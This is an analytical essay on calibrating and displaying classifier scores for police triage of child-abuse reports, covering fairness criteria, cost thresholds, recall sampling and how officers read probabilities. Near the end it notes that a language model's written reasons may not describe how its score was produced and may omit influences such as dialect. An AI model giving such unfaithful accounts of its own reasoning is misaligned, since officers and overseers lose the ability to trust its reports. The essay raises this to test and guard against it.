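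The average of a group's calibrated scores equals its base rate *b*. If *x* is the average score of true cases and *y* that of harmless ones, then *b* = *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*, or *b*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does little to remove this restriction.

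Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found the scores calibrated. All of these findings could be true at once because recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black and 39% for white defendants.

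The argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 30% corresponds to a 30% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another, an officer has a reason to treat identical scores differently. The argument for equal false-positive rates is that harmless people in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to deserve more suspicion. Chouldechova focuses on settings where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, because unequal error rates then lead to unequal punishment. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one criterion over the other.

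Which measures matter most for a content score should depend on what happens to a flagged item. When officers use the score only to choose what to read, calibration and recall in each group seem most important, because a missed item can leave a victim without help. When a flag leads to a search of somebody's account, the false-positive rate deserves more weight, because innocent people may be searched.

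Avon and Somerset's "bias check" compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. It did not measure calibration or error rates within each group. Groups with equal average scores can have very different error rates, and if their true base rates differ, the scores must be miscalibrated for at least one group.

### Base rates that reflect where police looked

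A recorded base rate depends on whom police investigated as well as on the group itself, which the arithmetic above ignores. Suppose two language groups each send the invented unit 5,000 items, of which 250 are true cases. Officers open a random 40% of the first group's items and 10% of the second's, and find 100 and 25 true cases. If the unit treats unopened items as harmless, it records base rates of 2% and 0.5%, although the true rate in both groups is 5%.

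The odds correction would then build this difference into the scores. An item that the balanced model scores at 0.90 would get a corrected probability of 16% in the first group and 4% in the second, even if the content was identical. Officers would open more of the first group's items and find more true cases there, which would appear to confirm the difference.

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, describes an English force that tried to reduce such bias in its scores for offenders. The model used only data about offending, limited to offences that had led to a conviction or were still before a court. Marciniak did not test whether this reduced bias. The restriction would exclude unsupported suspicions, but convictions still depend on whom police investigate. A content unit can instead calculate each group's base rate from a random sample that includes unflagged items.

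## Setting thresholds and ordering the queue

Officers need more than a calibrated probability to decide which item to open next. If a unit sorts by probability alone, the surest cases come first, and many of these are files that have circulated for years. Reports that look alike can also lead to very different findings. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, which draws on interviews with 66 people in technology companies, law enforcement and civil society, describes two reports that each concern one person uploading one illegal file. One leads nowhere and the other uncovers ongoing abuse by the uploader, but nothing in the reports indicates which is which. The researchers added in Lawfare, an American legal affairs outlet, that officers believe they often pursue the wrong reports.

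### Likelihood and severity

For each item, a unit should store separate numbers for the probability that it is what the unit fears and the value of reviewing it early if it is. That value depends on urgency as well as severity. For example, a film of a grave assault that police solved ten years ago is still severe, but reviewing it today instead of next month may change very little.

Multiplying the two numbers gives a priority. Each weight in the table is the number of routine reviews the unit would give up to find one case of that kind. The three weights in each column heading apply to the chat, the new picture and the old file, in that order.

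| Invented item | Probability | Weights 100, 20, 1 | Weights 50, 20, 1 | Weights 5, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat that suggests a child is in present danger | 10% | 10 (first) | 5 (second) | 0.5 (third) |
| New picture of an unidentified child | 40% | 8 (second) | 8 (first) | 1.2 (first) |
| Old, widely shared abuse file | 90% | 0.9 (third) | 0.9 (third) | 0.9 (second) |

The chat comes before the old file as long as present danger counts more than nine times as much as old material. It comes before the new picture only if danger counts more than four times as much as new material. People can reasonably disagree about these ratios, and they can see what they disagree about if probability and severity are stored as separate numbers. A single rating combines the two, so an officer using the Australian Federal Police tool that Mount and colleagues designed, for instance, can't tell from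 the rating alone whether a tip is probably true or would only be very serious if it were true.

Ramachandran's priority score has no term for likelihood, so a false report about an infant could go to the top of a queue of raw tips.

The tips already contain some of the information needed to set the weights. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes the fields of a CyberTipline report, which include tags for live streaming, viral files and possible memes. There is also a four-class industry scale that separates younger from older children and sex acts from other sexual images. A live streaming tag is a reason for urgency, while a viral tag suggests that early review is less useful. But the Stanford researchers found that many companies fill in these fields poorly, so a unit should treat an empty field as unknown, not as "no".

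### The cost threshold

Weights put items in order, but they don't yet show where to stop. Let *p* be the probability that an item is a true case, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Leaving the item unread has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and reading it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Reading is therefore the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

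If a unit judges a miss to be 19 times as bad as a wasted review, its threshold is 5%, and it should read everything scored at or above that. At exactly 5%, officers waste 19 reviews for each true case they find, which the unit considers as bad as missing that case.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule in general form and noted that the costs can be time or the severity of an illness as well as money. He also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. In a well-known set of loan data, a bank's cost is 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two refusal costs are inconsistent, because refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is.

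Police can make the same mistake by forgetting that true cases also take time to review. If a unit values a find at 20 reviews, it has to subtract the one review needed to make the find, so a miss loses it the equivalent of 19 reviews. Forgetting this barely changes the threshold here, but if a find were worth only two reviews, the threshold would wrongly be 33% instead of 50%.

When weights are measured in routine reviews, each item's threshold is 1 divided by its weight. Under the first set of weights, the threshold is 1% for the chat, 5% for the new picture and 100% for the old file. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes using a separate threshold for each record when the consequences of misclassification differ. Any item with a priority above 1 is worth reading, so the old file, at 0.9, falls just short.

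This assumes that every item takes equally long to review. If the chat takes as long to read as 60 pictures, its threshold rises from 1% to 60%, and a 10% chance of danger no longer justifies opening it. Most officers would open it anyway, which implies that they value finding a child in danger at 600 picture reviews or more. The unit should then raise its weight of 100 to match.

The costs also affect which software a unit should buy. Net benefit, a measure from medicine, counts the true cases found and subtracts the false alarms at their relative cost. With *t* for the threshold and *n* for all items,

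net benefit = (true cases found − false alarms × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / *n*

The hypothetical unit's software flagged 450 true cases and 475 harmless items out of 10,000. At a threshold of 5%, its net benefit is (450 − 475/19) / 10,000, or 0.0425. Reading all 10,000 items would give (500 − 9,500/19) / 10,000, or zero, so at this threshold reading everything is no better than reading nothing.

The Brier score can rank the wrong tool first for this job. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared two tests in a population where one patient in five was ill. The first finds 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of healthy patients, while the second finds 50% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. The second had the better Brier score. At a 5% threshold, where missing an illness counts as 19 times as bad as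 treating a healthy patient, the first had the higher net benefit, at 0.169 compared with 0.098. A unit that is mainly worried about missing cases should therefore compare suppliers by net benefit at its own threshold.

### A threshold for each step

The 5% threshold applies only to reading. If police searched homes at 5%, they would search 19 innocent households for every guilty one. Each step needs a threshold that fits the harm that step can do. Each step also concerns a different event, so it needs evidence that the content score doesn't contain.

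| Step | What has to be probable | Further evidence | False alarm : miss (invented) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the item | It is a true case | None beyond the report | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Preserve the account's data | The account holds evidence that may disappear | Account activity and the company's deletion practice | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Identify the user | Whoever used the account committed an offence | The full conversation, or signs that the user knew what the file was | 1 : 1 | 50% |
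| Search a home | This person committed it and evidence is at this address | Who used the connection at that time, and who lives there now | 4 : 1 | 80% |

The last row uses the same ratio as a worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The more intrusive steps must still meet legal standards of suspicion, however favourable the ratio. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) likewise describes warrants and arrests as options police consider only once they have enough information to intervene.

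The threshold for preserving data should be low, because nobody has to read the data at that stage and evidence can be lost during a delay. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that companies had often deleted preserved material by the time police followed up on an actionable report.

Reading a file takes more work, however, when police need a warrant to open it. A US federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs one if nobody at the platform had viewed the reported file. Where that rule applies, a low threshold for reading may require more warrant applications than the unit can write.

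Officers should not carry the score forward as independent evidence. If software gave a picture 32% and an officer then recognises it as a medical photograph, the officer has understood the same pixels better, so the 32% adds nothing. Later steps may also call for a different tool. British police use KIRAT to assess how likely a suspect who views indecent images of children is to become a contact offender, according to the police inspectorate HMICFRS's definition, *Kent internet risk assessment tool (KIRAT)*. A picture's score cannot measure that risk because it rates the picture, not the suspect.

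### When officers cannot read everything

Suppose the invented unit has to use a weaker tool, and its officers can review only 1,000 of the 10,000 items. They review the 1,000 with the highest scores, which include 400 of the 500 true cases. The other 600 they review are not true cases, and 100 true cases remain among the 9,000 unreviewed items, or one in 90.

The number of officers now sets the cutoff. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) also distinguishes between the threshold that follows from costs and the one that limited resources allow. If the 1,000th item has a probability of 8%, the unit stops there even though its stated costs call for 5%. It is acting as if a miss were only 11.5 times as bad as a wasted review.

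This gap can help make the case for more staff. Suppose 400 items score between 5% and 8%, with an average of 6%. Reading them would find about 24 more true cases, and by the unit's own costs the work would be worth doing. A manager can give that figure to whoever controls the budget, and it is more informative than a backlog of 9,000.

The unit should fill its 1,000 places by priority if its items differ in urgency. It may then find fewer than 400 true cases but reach more children in danger. Officers also need to be able to depart from the list. Police Chief Magazine's *Effective Case Triage* recommends structured professional judgment, in which a tool informs the decision and the professional adds exceptional factors that the tool doesn't cover. If officers record their reasons for moving an item up, the unit can later check whether those items were true cases.

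### Reading a random sample of the rest

The 100 missed cases in this example are hypothetical. A real unit would know only that 400 of the 1,000 items it reviewed were true cases. It would get the same result whether the unread items included ten true cases or a thousand, so it has to review a random sample of them to estimate how many it is missing.

If officers review a random 300 of the 9,000 items, they should expect to find about three true cases. Each sampled item stands for 30 unread ones, so three finds suggest 90 misses and an estimated recall of 400/490, or 82%. The true recall is 80%, but an estimate this close would be largely luck, because the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 260 misses. If the sample contained no true cases, the unit could be 95% confident only that it had missed fewer than about 90.

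Lawyers who search large document collections for relevant evidence have the same problem. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recounts how their field became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that a client learns little more from such phrases than the size of the sample.

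For example, the invented unit's elusion is 1.1%, so an error of two points could nearly triple the estimated number of misses. The two-point margin is a worst case, which assumes that half the documents are relevant. With so few true cases, the margin would be about 0.4 points, or 62 to 138 misses, but officers would have to read more than twice as many extra items as they can handle in a month.

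If 300 of the unit's 1,000 reviews go to this sample, officers give up the items ranked 701 to 1,000. At an average probability of 10%, they would miss about 30 true cases to find three. Sampling 100 items a month for three months gives a sample of the same size and displaces fewer ranked items each month, but officers would take longer to notice a sudden change. Reviewers should get the sampled items mixed into their ordinary work without the scores, because they may read less carefully if they know that an item scored low.

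The unit can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily just below the cutoff, if it weights the results. Suppose it reviews 150 of the 1,000 items just below the cutoff and finds six true cases, then reviews 150 of the remaining 8,000 and finds one. Each reviewed item represents 6.7 items in the upper group and 53.3 in the lower group. The estimate is 6 × 6.7 + 1 × 53.3, or about 93 misses. Without weights, finding seven cases in 300 reviews would give an estimate of 210 misses among the 9,000 items. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains why weights are also needed in medical studies that collect prediction data for every patient who falls ill but only a sample of the others.

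Nobody has a comparable estimate for CyberTipline reports as a whole. Techdirt, a technology news site, quotes the full Stanford report as saying that the share of reports that would uncover hands-on abuse, if police fully investigated them all, is unknown. Interviewees thought it was above 5%. Police could estimate the share by fully investigating a random sample of reports, but this would intrude on the people investigated, so it is much harder to justify than opening a random file.

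### When calibration changes a decision

If the unit reads the 1,000 items with the highest scores, a correction that keeps all items in the same order doesn't change which ones the unit reads, even if the top score falls from 99% to 84%.

This stops being true once the unit multiplies probabilities by weights. Suppose the chat has a raw score of 0.50 and a weight of 100, and the new picture has a raw score of 0.90 and a weight of 20. The products are 50 and 18, so the chat comes first. If Platt scaling corrects the scores to 5% and 32%, the products become 5 and 6.4, and the picture comes first, even though it had the higher score both before and after the correction.

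Calibration also matters when a fixed probability triggers an action. *To do or not to do* (2021) says that a cost threshold requires calibrated probabilities, because uncalibrated scores can only rank items. Assel and colleagues calculated the net benefit of models that rank patients equally well. At a 5% threshold, it was 0.160 for the calibrated model and 0.092 for one that severely underestimated risk. Flores and colleagues point out that a unit with a single threshold needs good calibration only there, since an item far above or below it gets the same decision anyway. But the unit will need good calibration elsewhere too if its costs change, or if it tells anyone the probability.

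The web-security study by Kisielewicz and colleagues illustrates the difference between a ranked queue and a fixed threshold. It tested two-tier triage, in which a fast model closes most requests to a website and sends the rest to a slower, more careful examiner. The examiner never sees an attack that the fast model closes. One rule set the cutoff so that about 5% of harmless traffic went to the slow tier. The researchers recalibrated every model, but under this rule recalibration changed the decisions of only one, whose scores it reduced to a constant.

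They also withheld one kind of attack at a time from training and calibration. One was path traversal, an attempt to reach files outside a website's public folder. Over ten training runs, the detector ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of these attacks a probability below 5%. A fixed threshold of 5% would have closed those. The ranked rule still sent 50% to 81% of the path traversal attacks to the slow tier, because its cutoff was below 5% and some of the attacks scored higher than most harmless requests.

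The probabilities in this study rest on the assumption that half of all requests are attacks. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, a stated 90% means about 0.9%, which is another reason to set the cutoff by workload. But ranking didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. ModernBERT's main runs sent 99.8% of path traversal attacks to the slow tier when the training data included that kind of attack, but only about 55% when it didn't.

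The researchers projected what this would mean for a service with ten million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks of the unfamiliar kind. Under a rule based on conformal prediction, ModernBERT would close 6,509 of those attacks, compared with 248 for the commercial model Jev, whose undisclosed training data may have included such attacks. These rates don't apply to chats or pictures. But police also receive kinds of material that are new to their software, and they would find misses like these only by checking a sample of closed items.

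One source's false alarms can also fill up a ranked queue. Jev sent 88% of the harmless requests from one host, whose software kept sending a stray pair of brackets, to the slow tier. It sent none of the harmless requests from 11 of the 21 busiest hosts there. A police unit could limit how many of its 1,000 queue places one platform can take until someone has checked a few of that platform's items.

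### Rights and stated costs

Many people will object to this arithmetic because it treats rights as something to be weighed against other harms. If searching an innocent person's home is just another harm to be weighed, a unit can justify any number of such searches by rating the harm of a missed child high enough. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do "technical" design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, warn that seemingly technical choices by the developers of criminal justice tools can create serious constitutional dangers. Drawing on three tools that assess the risk posed by individuals, they conclude that such choices make abuse of power more likely and can increase the scale of injustice. A threshold can easily be such a choice, especially if a supplier ships it as a default.

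The usual reply is that any threshold implies a weighing of harms, even if nobody has stated it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* also describes a treatment threshold as an implicit ratio of harms. By the same logic, a default threshold of 50% in a police tool implies that false alarms and misses are equally bad. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County in the US, cites the concern that agencies that buy such tools let the developers' design decisions function as policy.

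This reply is a convincing argument for writing the ratio down, but it doesn't defeat the objection, because knowing the implied ratio doesn't make a search permissible. The man with the biopsy bears both harms himself and can choose his own ratio. In police work, a false alarm harms the person whose home is searched and a miss harms a child, and neither has agreed to the trade-off.

It seems better to weigh the consequences of errors only when choosing among steps that police may already take, and to rule out other steps regardless of the numbers. A unit can weigh those consequences to decide which reports its officers open first, and still have a rule that no score alone ever leads to a search.

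## Telling an investigator what the score means

An officer can follow a rule against searching on a score alone only if the screen makes clear what the score means. The invented unit has reviewed 300 pictures with a raw score of 0.90, and 96 of them, or 32%, were true cases. The unit could display that result in several ways when the next picture with a score of 0.90 arrives.

| Display | What the officer sees |
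|---|---|
| Raw score | 90% |
| Calibrated percentage | 32% |
| Frequency | 96 of 300 items like this one were true cases |
| Words | "Unlikely" |
| Colour | Amber, if red starts at 50% |
| Rank | 600th of this month's 10,000 items |
| Likelihood ratio | About 9, or "weak support" |

The same picture could be described as "90%", "32%" or "unlikely". An officer told "90%" would go straight to it, while one told "unlikely" might not open it, even though 32% is far above the unit's 5% threshold for reading.

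### Percentages and frequencies

The confidence a system displays changes what people do. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessing loans relied more on the system's prediction when it showed high confidence and more on the loan's details when it showed low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer care, low displayed confidence reduced trust and agreement and slowed diagnosis, while high confidence raised trust slightly. The display can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions, which in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averaged nearly 5.9 out of 7 when the system showed high certainty and 5.5 to 5.7 when it showed low certainty.

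People's reactions to a confidence score help if the score is right. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing a system's confidence led people to follow the system more when it was correct and less when it was incorrect. But an officer who reacts the same way to a raw score of 90% will trust a flag that is wrong two times out of three. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) tells designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them, which rules out showing an unchecked raw score as a percentage.

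The best-known alternative to a percentage is a natural frequency, a count such as "32 out of 100". Research on natural frequencies mostly uses problems like the one below, which uses the invented unit's figures.

Here is the question in percentages. Suppose 5% of items are true cases, and the software flags 90% of true cases and 5% of harmless items. How likely is a flagged item to be a true case?

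One way to explain a flag to an investigator is to use frequencies. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items are true cases, and the software flags 450 of these and 475 of the 9,500 harmless items. Of the 925 flagged items, 450 are true cases, or about 49%.

The answer to both versions is 450 out of 925, or 49%, but in the second the reader only has to do one addition. When the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage compared the two formats in 1995, 48% of participants answered correctly with frequencies and 22% with probabilities, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*.

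Later studies found the same advantage, though often with fewer correct answers. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 38.8% of managers' answers were correct with frequencies and 19.7% with percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extended the finding to more complicated problems. A meta-analysis put the averages at 24% and 4%, so about three quarters of people still answered incorrectly with frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) attributes some of these errors to the many participants who translated the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. The newest review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli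 and Thompson, 2026), reports that accuracy with frequencies typically ranges from 20% to 50%, depending on the task.

This research supports using counts to teach officers why a flagged item is often harmless. It is weaker evidence about how to display the score, because the participants had to calculate a probability, which the unit has already done for the officer. Officers may understand "32%" just as well as "32 in 100". I still prefer the frequency because it makes the unit state what it counted. An officer could take "32%" to mean that the software is 32% sure, or that the picture is moderately serious. Those mistakes are harder to make with "96 of 300 reviewed items like this one were true cases".

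The unit should also express every score out of the same number. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, review 17 papers on how people understand forensic evidence. In one experiment, 18% of participants took a "1 in 100,000" chance of a coincidental match for stronger evidence than a "1 in 10 million" chance. "5 in 100" and "32 in 100" are therefore safer than "1 in 20" and "1 in 3".

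### Words such as "likely"

Intelligence agencies mostly express probability in words and publish scales that define those words. The British scale is the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. The American scale is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

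| UK yardstick | Range | ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

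A probability of 42% is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale but "unlikely" on the US one. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists other scales on which "likely" starts at 60% (NATO) or 66% (the European Food Safety Authority and the UN's climate panel). The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them, so a unit that wanted software to assign the words would have to decide what to call a score that falls in a gap, such as 38%.

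Readers who haven't seen a scale for probability words decide for themselves what the words mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) studied how 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, interpreted such words. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors meant. The researchers calculated how far each person's range overlapped with the official range.

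| What readers had | Average overlap with ICD 203 | Best estimate inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown when the mouse hovers over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is a strict measure. Someone who thinks "likely" means 60% to 70% is well within the official 55% to 80%, but gets an overlap of only 40%. The measure in the last column is less strict and shows the same pattern. Even when readers could see the official range, they put nearly a fifth of their best estimates outside it. The link and the hover text helped little because fewer than half of the participants used them, so a police display shouldn't hide its definitions behind either. An earlier study of climate reports also found that brackets helped, but they raised the share of best estimates inside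 the official range only from 21% to 30%.

"Unlikely" caused the most trouble, with best estimates varying much more than for "likely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points compared with 13). This is a problem for content scores because most of the items worth reading have a probability below 50%. In the invented unit's test of 1,000 items, 960 had a corrected probability below 40%, and those included 27 of the 50 true cases. On the American scale, more than half of the true cases would reach officers with the label "unlikely" or a weaker one.

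PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so numbers could make them look too precise. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, calls the ICD 203 scale restrictive and recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely". Both objections make sense for an analyst weighing a few conflicting reports, but they have much less force for a calibrated score, which comes from counting outcomes and which the software can supply without debate. ICD 203 also does not cover purely law enforcement information.

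People can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "1/10" to its probability wording between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but later accepted them. If a police unit wants to keep words, it should print the number next to each one and name the scale. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research consistently criticises using probability words alone.

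### Colours, ranks and likelihood ratios

Colour bands have the same problem as words, and they also leave unclear whether red means probable, grave or urgent. The UK government's *Legal Risk Guidance* (2015) describes a similar confusion among government lawyers. Some gave percentages, others wrote of a "significant chance of winning" and others used traffic lights, so ministers did not always get a clear picture of the risk. Colour bands also exaggerate small differences between scores on either side of a cutoff, since 49% could be amber and 51% red.

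A colour can work if it stands for an action instead of a quantity. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* recommends expressing confidence as a suggested action where possible. "Red: open today" does this, if the unit has set the threshold for red. A rank helps an officer decide what to open next, but an officer who sees only "600th" can't tell whether the picture is probably harmless.

Forensic scientists often use likelihood ratios, and a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives a verbal scale for them. On the version that Morrison and colleagues reproduce, a ratio of 2 to 10 is "weak support", which covers the invented picture's ratio of about 9. A ratio of 10 to 100 is "moderate", 100 to 1,000 "moderately strong" and 1,000 to 10,000 "strong". Two further steps reach "extremely strong" at one million.

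"Weak support" would probably mislead an officer here. In two of the papers that Morrison and colleagues review, experimenters described a ratio of about 5 as "weak or limited" support, and people treated this evidence for a claim as evidence against it, which is known as a weak-evidence effect. The picture's ratio of 9 falls in the same band, but it raises the probability from 5% to 32%.

To measure how people use a ratio, researchers ask for their odds before and after they hear it, and divide the second by the first. An officer who moves from odds of 1 to 19 to even odds has treated the evidence as 19 times more probable for a true case than for a false one, whatever ratio the screen showed. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may notice a difference between two ratios only if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, ratios of 9 and 90 would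 make a similar impression, although in the invented unit they correspond to probabilities of 32% and 83%. The review concludes that existing research does not show which format is best. None of the studies tested wording that keeps the form of a ratio, such as "much more probable if".

With a likelihood ratio, the officer also has to supply the base rate. A Swedish scale in NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* (2024) starts its first positive level at a ratio of 6, which means a probability of 86% if the starting odds were even. In the invented unit, where the starting odds are 1 to 19, the same ratio gives 24%. An expert in court may have good reasons to leave the starting odds to others, but an officer working through a queue needs the final probability.

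### A specimen notice

The unit could put the following notice next to the picture. All its details are invented.

> This picture came from a platform report, and nobody in this unit has opened it yet. Of 300 reviewed pictures from platform reports with the same raw score, 96 were true cases and 204 were not. That is about 32 in 100 (95% interval 27 to 37), compared with about 5 in 100 among all items we receive. A true case is a picture that a trained reviewer in this unit found, within 30 days, to meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The software analysed only the picture, without messages, account history or information about how the picture reached the account. The last check was on 1 September 2026, using items received in July, and the sample contained too few AI-generated pictures to check them separately. This figure is for deciding how soon to open the picture.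 It is not evidence that the account holder committed an offence, or grounds for a search or arrest. It does not measure how severe the content is or whether a child is in danger now, and it should not be used as input to another scoring system.

By contrast, a screen might show only "90% HIGH RISK". The 90% is a raw score, so an officer who opened 100 such pictures expecting 90 true cases would find about 32. "Risk" doesn't identify an event, and "high" could refer to likelihood or severity. The officer also can't tell that the software never had the messages that might explain the picture.

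The notice gives both 96 and 204 because wording that mentions only one side can influence people. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment described as having "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", even though other people assigned the two phrases the same probability.

The interval of 27 to 37 shows how precisely the unit can estimate the whole group's rate from 300 items. Training should make clear that it doesn't mean this picture's risk lies somewhere between "low" and "high". A narrower group would match the picture more closely but give a less precise rate. If the unit counted only pictures from the same platform and found ten true cases among 30, the interval would run from about 17 to 53.

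The ban on feeding the figure into another system guards against "chaining", in which one system's output becomes the next one's input and errors compound. The term comes from Lawal's *AI for intelligence, investigations and public protection*. A second program would receive 0.32 without the notice.

Most of this long notice is the same for every picture in the group, so officers don't have to read it all 200 times a week. They need to study it only when it changes, but the count and the list of barred uses should stay visible for every item.

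### "90% accurate" and "90% likely"

Suppose a supplier tells the invented unit that a new tool is 90% accurate for both true cases and harmless items. Of 10,000 items, it would correctly flag 450 of the 500 true cases and wrongly flag 950 of the 9,500 harmless ones. A flagged item would therefore have only a 32% chance of being a true case (450 of 1,400 flags).

Accuracy is the share of all items that a tool sorts correctly, while likelihood is the chance that the item on the screen is a true case. An officer who sees "90% accurate" next to a flagged picture will naturally think it describes that picture, so the two figures should never appear together without an explanation. A unit that has to show both could write, "The software sorts 90 of every 100 items correctly. Of every 100 items it flags, 32 are true cases."

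Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues report on a British workshop in November 2025 where police, officials and researchers tested language models. A participant discussing interview transcripts said that "95% accuracy sounds good", but that the other 5% could be the difference between a confession and something innocuous. A transcript that was only 80% accurate might just be missing "ums and ahs".

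The word "confidence" adds to the confusion because software suppliers often use it for a raw score, while intelligence analysts use it for the strength of the basis for a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University, an American government institution, counts the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The specimen notice therefore avoids the word.

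### Explaining the software and examining the item

Many tools add an explanation to the score, such as highlighted words or parts of an image, similar past cases, or written reasons. The explanation describes how the software reached its score, but it is not evidence about whether the item is a true case.

The photographs that the father in San Francisco took for his son's doctor illustrate the difference. If Google's classifier had highlighted the part of the picture that raised the score, it would presumably have highlighted the child's genitals. This would have correctly explained the score, but the moderator would have learned nothing new. The evidence that mattered was the nurse's request for pictures, which the classifier didn't have.

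Highlighted words are more useful because an officer can read them in context. If the software marks "this is our secret" in a chat, the evidence is the phrase itself, and the highlight only helps the officer find it. But the highlight can draw attention away from an unmarked message showing that the chat is between two brothers planning a birthday surprise. The highlighted words may also have had little effect on the score. A unit can check this by deleting the marked phrase and scoring the chat again. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 means the phrase had a large effect, while a fall to 0.89 means it had almost none.

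Similar past cases are closer to evidence because their outcomes are known, but the choice of cases can mislead. Three similar pictures that all turned out to be illegal look convincing, even if 204 of the 300 pictures in the group were harmless. The software should therefore choose cases at random from the group, or show the ten most similar ones whatever their outcomes. Short written descriptions in place of the pictures would spare officers from seeing more abuse images than necessary.

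Prose reasons need the most caution, because the reasons a language model writes may not describe how the score was produced. If a separate classifier produced the score, the language model has no direct access to that process. If the language model gave the score first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons may only be a plausible justification for a number already in the text. Reasons written before the score can also omit something that influenced it.

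A unit can test for omissions in the model's stated reasons by changing something those reasons don't include. If rewriting a chat in another dialect raises the score, but the stated reasons refer only to "requests for secrecy" both times, they leave out the effect of dialect.

Even an inaccurate account of the model can lead an officer to real evidence. If it mentions a request for a child's address at 21:14, the officer can open that message and check. A list of messages to check is also easier to correct than a persuasive paragraph. Ogbonna and colleagues describe a workshop in which participants tested video summaries and strongly preferred time-stamped bullet points to a polished account. One explained that "we invent narratives" when we read connected text. Another worried that an error in a summary would persist when a case passed to the next officer.

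Explanations may also have less effect than designers hope. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explaining the verdict or the system's uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the system. In *Engaging with AI*, people considered detailed reasoning helpful, but it did not immediately change how much they relied on the AI.

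### An experiment with retired officers

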